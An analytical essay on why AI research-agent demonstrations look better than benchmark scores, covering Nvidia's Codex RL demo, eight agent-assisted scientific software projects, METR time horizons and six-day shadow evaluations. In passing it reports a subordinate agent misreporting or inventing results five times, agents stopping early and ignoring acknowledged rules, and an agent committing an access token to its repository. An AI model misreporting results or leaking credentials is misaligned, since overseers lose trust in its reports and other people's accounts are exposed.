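Nvidia's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills*, published in July 2026, describes a demonstration in enough detail to show what people contributed to it. Codex, running GPT-5.5, prepared a cloud machine with one GPU for reinforcement learning. It downloaded a small model that answers questions about images, resolved dependency problems and continued until one training step worked, which took 40 minutes to an hour. It then wrote a new task, counting coloured stars in generated pictures, and trained the model on it. Accuracy on 64 test pictures rose from 25.0% to 96.9%.

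The model answered correctly on 16 pictures before this training and on 50 after a first short run. A run with 2,048 training examples brought it to 61, and a longer run with 4,096 examples brought it to 62. The overall gain is far too large to be chance, but the last step added only one picture, so it is no evidence that the extra data and training helped.

People had done much of the preparation. Nvidia makes the training software and runs the cloud service, and the machine came with the repository already downloaded. Codex also had three guides, which Nvidia calls skills. One gave the machine's rules, such as where to store large files. Another instructed Codex to keep a diary so that it could recover its goal after an interruption, and the third explained how to run experiments, starting with a baseline and logging every attempt. A person chose the star task and pointed Codex to a similar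 existing task as a reference.

The person also named the training method, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples with the right answers. In an earlier session, a reinforcement learning method called GRPO had not improved accuracy, and Codex had proposed supervised fine-tuning instead. The best-known number from this reinforcement learning demonstration therefore came from supervised fine-tuning.

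Nvidia does not report how many sessions it ran, how many failed or how often a person stepped in. It does say that agents commonly forget their goal in long sessions, stop early after a follow-up question, or repeat training runs too short to show anything.

| | Nvidia's demonstration | DeployBench |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Prepared, with the repository downloaded | Fresh, without GPU drivers |
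| Guidance | Three written guides and a similar task as a reference | A prompt, the paper and its repository |
| Goal | A person names the task and the training method | The agent works out a suitable test from the paper |
| Time | 40 to 60 minutes for setup, then up to five hours for training | 10 to 60 minutes |
| Attempts reported | A successful session, with a mention of an earlier failure | All 255 |
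| Check | An evaluation program that the agent set up | A hidden verifier |

### Eight projects in scientific software

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, 2026) describes eight projects in which researchers used coding agents to maintain, speed up or rewrite scientific software, mostly for biology. (This is a third Li, who works at OpenAI. The co-authors come from OpenAI, other companies, universities and research institutes.) One new program replaced 15 older ones that check the quality of genetic data, and cut their combined running time on a large dataset from over 15 hours to 15 minutes.

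In seven of the eight projects, a substantial part of the human work was designing and running checks. The agents' mistakes often produced believable output. In a rewrite of the statistics package bayesm, for example, an agent inverted a setting, so the program used 1/x where it should have used x. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, researchers found a second error in the same method only after testing it on thousands of artificial datasets with known answers.

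Another team rebuilt STAR, a program that matches fragments of genetic code to their places in a genome. The team had to trace individual fragments through both programs to get beyond 90% agreement with the original. The new version eventually agreed with STAR on more than 99.8% of 10,000 yeast fragments.

The checks can be wrong. In the HelixForge project, a faulty test reported a problem that did not exist, and the agent changed the program in response. Checks on synthetic data can also overstate improvements. An agent made the genome program hifiasm 25.1% faster on synthetic data it had not been tuned on, but only 14.7% faster on real human data.

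HI.SIM, a program that simulates DNA sequencing, was the exception. The agent wrote its own tests and cut the running time by 31% with almost no human involvement. The new output had to match the old output byte for byte, which left little room for judgement.

The contributors wrote up their own projects after finishing them, and Li and colleagues did not independently repeat every test. OpenAI also sells one of the agents the projects used. The collection is therefore good evidence of the kind of work that remains for people, but it cannot show how often such projects succeed.

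### Choosing which runs to show

The simplest explanation for the gap is that people publish their successes. On PostTrainBench, for example, a company that published only GPT-5.1 Codex Max's best run on function calling could probably report about 89% instead of the average of 30.8%.

The same problem affects papers written by AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many such papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. The developers of AI Scientist-v2 avoided this by disclosing that they had submitted three papers to a workshop and that one had scored above the acceptance threshold.

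Selection can clearly produce a large gap between demonstrations and benchmark scores. Whether it did so in Nvidia's case is unknown, because the account mentions one failed session but not how many were run. A success rate such as "four of five sessions succeeded" would take one line and give a researcher much more information than a second successful example.

### Preparation and rescue

Written guidance improves results, although the best measurement comes from a different system, SetupX. Its stored lessons helped it configure ten more repositories out of 100. That gain is useful but much smaller than the gap between a polished demonstration and DeployBench's best score. Nvidia's guides may have helped more because they were written for one machine and one repository.

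The effect of human help is harder to measure. In the randomised experiment in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, people had to help the agent in about a quarter of the sessions. On a benchmark, the agent would have had to continue alone, and some of those attempts would probably have failed.

A person can also prevent errors by dividing the work. Nvidia gave Codex separate instructions for the setup, the star task and the training, so somebody could look at each result before starting the next stage. In another part of the demonstration, Nvidia gave Codex a single instruction to read a paper, implement its reinforcement learning algorithm, test the code and begin a ten-hour training campaign. Nvidia calls this instruction intentionally demanding and recommends that users review the plan and the code before a long run.

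### Errors that build up

The field report's clearest case of accumulating errors is a failed attempt to update MHCflurry, a program that predicts which protein fragments the immune system will recognise. In early 2025, the developer Sergey Feldman tried to move it from TensorFlow to PyTorch with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. He gave up after a week and about 200 commits, having converted one component. He later concluded that the models' mistakes had compounded too severely.

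The second attempt, in early 2026, succeeded. Claude Code and Codex took turns writing and reviewing the code, changing nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files. The old and new versions gave almost identical predictions for 315 test cases.

Feldman thinks the better models explain the improvement, and that his earlier scaffold was not the main problem. He may be right, but the second attempt also had newer scaffolds and a second agent to review the work. Agents tested on SUPER scored much lower on full tasks than on single steps, which also fits his explanation, although they completed more full tasks than one would expect if errors were independent.

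### Tasks with clear answers

Li and colleagues report that agents were most effective when people could compare the result with an external reference, such as the output of the old program. Nvidia's star task has the same advantage. The program that draws the stars has the correct count, so it can produce any number of training examples and check every answer.

Benchmarks also need answers that a program or a judge can check, so this requirement cannot fully explain the gap between demonstrations and benchmarks. It does help explain why agents can look better in both than in ordinary work. According to The Decoder, METR found that the maintainers of real projects would reject about half of the solutions that SWE-bench Verified counts as correct because they pass its tests.

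METR had looked at this problem more broadly in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It introduced the time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most real ones. Real work rarely has automatic scoring, and it often involves other agents, limited resources, changing conditions and a need for high reliability.

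To estimate the effect, METR scored its longer tasks on 16 "messiness factors". Witkin reports in *Against the METR graph* that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He argues that METR should have made this its main result, because messier tasks are closer to real work. METR's main result was instead that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The trend was similar for both kinds of task. A review of METR's paper summarises the finding as follows: messiness hinders AI more than it hinders people, but models improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy tasks. If that continues, messy work is delayed and not out of reach. Suppose the time horizon on messy tasks is a quarter of the one on tidy tasks. The messy tasks are then two doublings behind:

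log₂(4) × 7 months = 14 months

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a faster doubling time of about 131 days for the period since 2023, which would shorten the delay to less than nine months. The factor of four is invented, so the result is not a forecast.

The 30% figure is also hard to interpret. It describes models released up to early 2025, so current agents would probably do better. Messier tasks may also take longer, which would explain part of the low success rate. METR chose the factors partly because they seemed difficult for current models, so some difference was likely from the start. However, a program could score all of these tasks, so even the messier half was tidier than much of a researcher's work.

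### Knowing the code already

People work much faster in a codebase they know. METR gave problems from its own code to outside programmers and to its own staff, and the staff were 5 to 18 times as fast. A task that took an outsider five hours would have taken the staff between 17 minutes and an hour.

Witkin uses this result to argue that METR overstates what agents can do. A "five-hour" task that an agent completes might take only an hour for the people who would normally do it. This is a reasonable objection to the absolute numbers, but it is weaker against the trend unless familiarity shortens long tasks more than short ones, which Witkin thinks is likely.

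The result may also help explain why demonstrations go well. Nvidia's guides gave Codex some of what an experienced colleague would know about the machine, and MHCflurry's developers supervised its conversion. An agent in SUPER, by contrast, had to work everything out from an obscure repository.

But METR timed people. Agents may depend less on familiarity because they read quickly and may have seen popular code in training. A better test would be to give the same agent the same tasks with and without the guides.

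### Six days on an unpublished question

None of these explanations covers tasks where the agent must decide what evidence would answer the question. Kirgis and colleagues designed "shadow evaluations" to test this. They give an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to grade what it writes. The agent cannot find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

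The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One is about whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits separately. The other is about an alarm that goes off when a model such as TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data. The alarm must work without access to the right answers and should not go off for harmless changes in the data.

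For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days in the OpenClaw scaffold, $3,000 for language model calls, and additional GPU credit. It could search the web, start other agents and request reviews from AI tools. The authors scored the paper on personality traits 2 out of 6 and the paper on the alarm 1 out of 6, both of which mean rejection.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. In one case, the agent worked out that four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing. The only technical obstacle that needed a person was a bug in OpenClaw. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

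The failures were in handling evidence and choosing a direction. The agent working on the alarm tested several of the model's internal signals, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but 0.60 on real ones.

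Both authors found the agents' first ideas sensible and close to their own, but the agents discarded these ideas after small tests. In the personality project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and kept its negative conclusion until the end.

More feedback did not help much. The agents' AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also spent less than half of their budget for language model calls. This resembles the premature stopping in DeployBench, except that here the agents had reviews showing that their work was not good enough.

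The agents showed little sign of dishonesty. They dropped attractive claims when the results did not support them. A subordinate agent misreported or invented a result five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are a very small sample, and both reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they openly acknowledge this.

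The low scores show that the agents' papers were not ready for a leading conference, but not how far the agents were behind a person with the same deadline. No human researcher tried to answer either question in six days, and most would probably not have produced a publishable paper in that time either. It would have helped if the reviewers had also graded a six-day human draft, without knowing which draft was the agent's.

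The result still rests on more than personal judgment, since the agents' AI reviewers found many of the same faults and anyone can check whether a few failed tests justify a general conclusion. The researchers also repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw most of the same problems, although this agent found a dataset with a real change in it. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing the paper.

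The study tested mid-2026 agents on two difficult questions, so it is not evidence of what future agents will be able to do. Newer models may do better, and the researchers plan further tests.

If the result holds more widely, it limits how much a fast engineering agent can speed up a whole project. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of the researchers, refers to Amdahl's law. If an agent makes a share p of the work k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

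overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose engineering takes 60% of a project's time and an agent does it 100 times as fast. The whole project becomes only 1 / (0.4 + 0.006) ≈ 2.5 times as fast, but a demonstration of the engineering alone would show the 100-fold speedup. The time spent on the other 40% could also grow, because somebody has to check what the agent produced.

### When the scores are too low

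Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are, partly because of time limits. Codex needed 40 minutes to an hour for the setup in Nvidia's demonstration, even with a prepared machine and written guides. Many DeployBench tasks allow less time than that, and over a quarter of the failed attempts ran out of time. Some of those agents might have finished with another half-hour, which a researcher would normally have given them.

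A weak scaffold can have a larger effect, as the rise in CORE-Bench scores with Claude Code showed. The scaffold may also have affected the shadow evaluations. The bug in OpenClaw forced the researchers to reset the agent's session 14 times in the alarm project and five times in the personality project, and the agent lost some of what it had learned each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this changed the outcome, since the two papers were similarly poor.

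Tests can also be faulty. CORE-Bench's grader rejected correct answers for more than a year before anyone noticed. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, METR removed some flawed tasks and added longer ones. Even after the update, METR had few tasks that the latest models could not do, so its tests could not show how much further the best agents could get.

These problems are a good reason to distrust a low score until somebody has read the logs. They are a weaker reason to distrust the results of the shadow evaluations. More time or money would not obviously have helped those agents, which left more than half of their budget unspent, and no automatic grader was involved in the final decision.

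### Work that the tests leave out

Benchmark agents usually have a machine to themselves, but many researchers share a cluster, a group of computers with a scheduling program that decides whose job runs next. An agent on a cluster has to request the right amount of memory, wait its turn and avoid filling a disk that other people need. Even on its own machine, Codex needed written rules about where to store its files. In one of the shadow evaluations, the agent saved an access token in its repository. On a shared project, that could have given other people access to a private account.

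Most of the benchmarks give an agent between ten minutes and a day, but longer runs add a different difficulty. In a week-long training run, the agent has to notice early if something is wrong and still remember at the end what the run was for. Nvidia warns that agents can lose track of their goal when the scaffold repeatedly compresses the record of a long session. The agents in the shadow evaluations had similar trouble over six days, ignoring rules about exploration and length that they had acknowledged early on.

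Research software also has developers who decide which changes to accept. In the field report, the developer of the quality-control program FastQC did not want to replace it with an agent's rewrite in another language, so the team added the improvements to the original program, which became three times as fast. OpenAI notes in its summary of the projects that mature software has undocumented conventions that nobody can reproduce by translating the code alone. An agent may have to ask a colleague about them, but benchmarks rarely include a colleague to ask.

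Most benchmarks use public code, which a model may have seen in training. Witkin estimates that about a third of METR's medium-length tasks have published solutions. Private code avoids this problem, but outsiders can't check the results. OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents succeed on their own come from internal work of this kind.

The largest omission may be software that nobody could run. A benchmark needs a reference solution, so its builders discard any repository that their experts cannot get to work. Li and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 98 programs for analysing biological data. More than half failed when the researchers followed the installation instructions, and 27.6% could not be installed even after further work.

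Suppose a benchmark excludes that 27.6% and an agent passes 80% of what remains. Its success rate on the full collection would be

0.80 × (1 − 0.276) ≈ 58%

unless it could install programs that had defeated the researchers. Some of those programs probably cannot be installed at all, for instance because a necessary file no longer exists. The best an agent can do with them is to find the missing file's last known location, explain what it tried and stop, and a benchmark made only of solvable tasks gives no credit for that.
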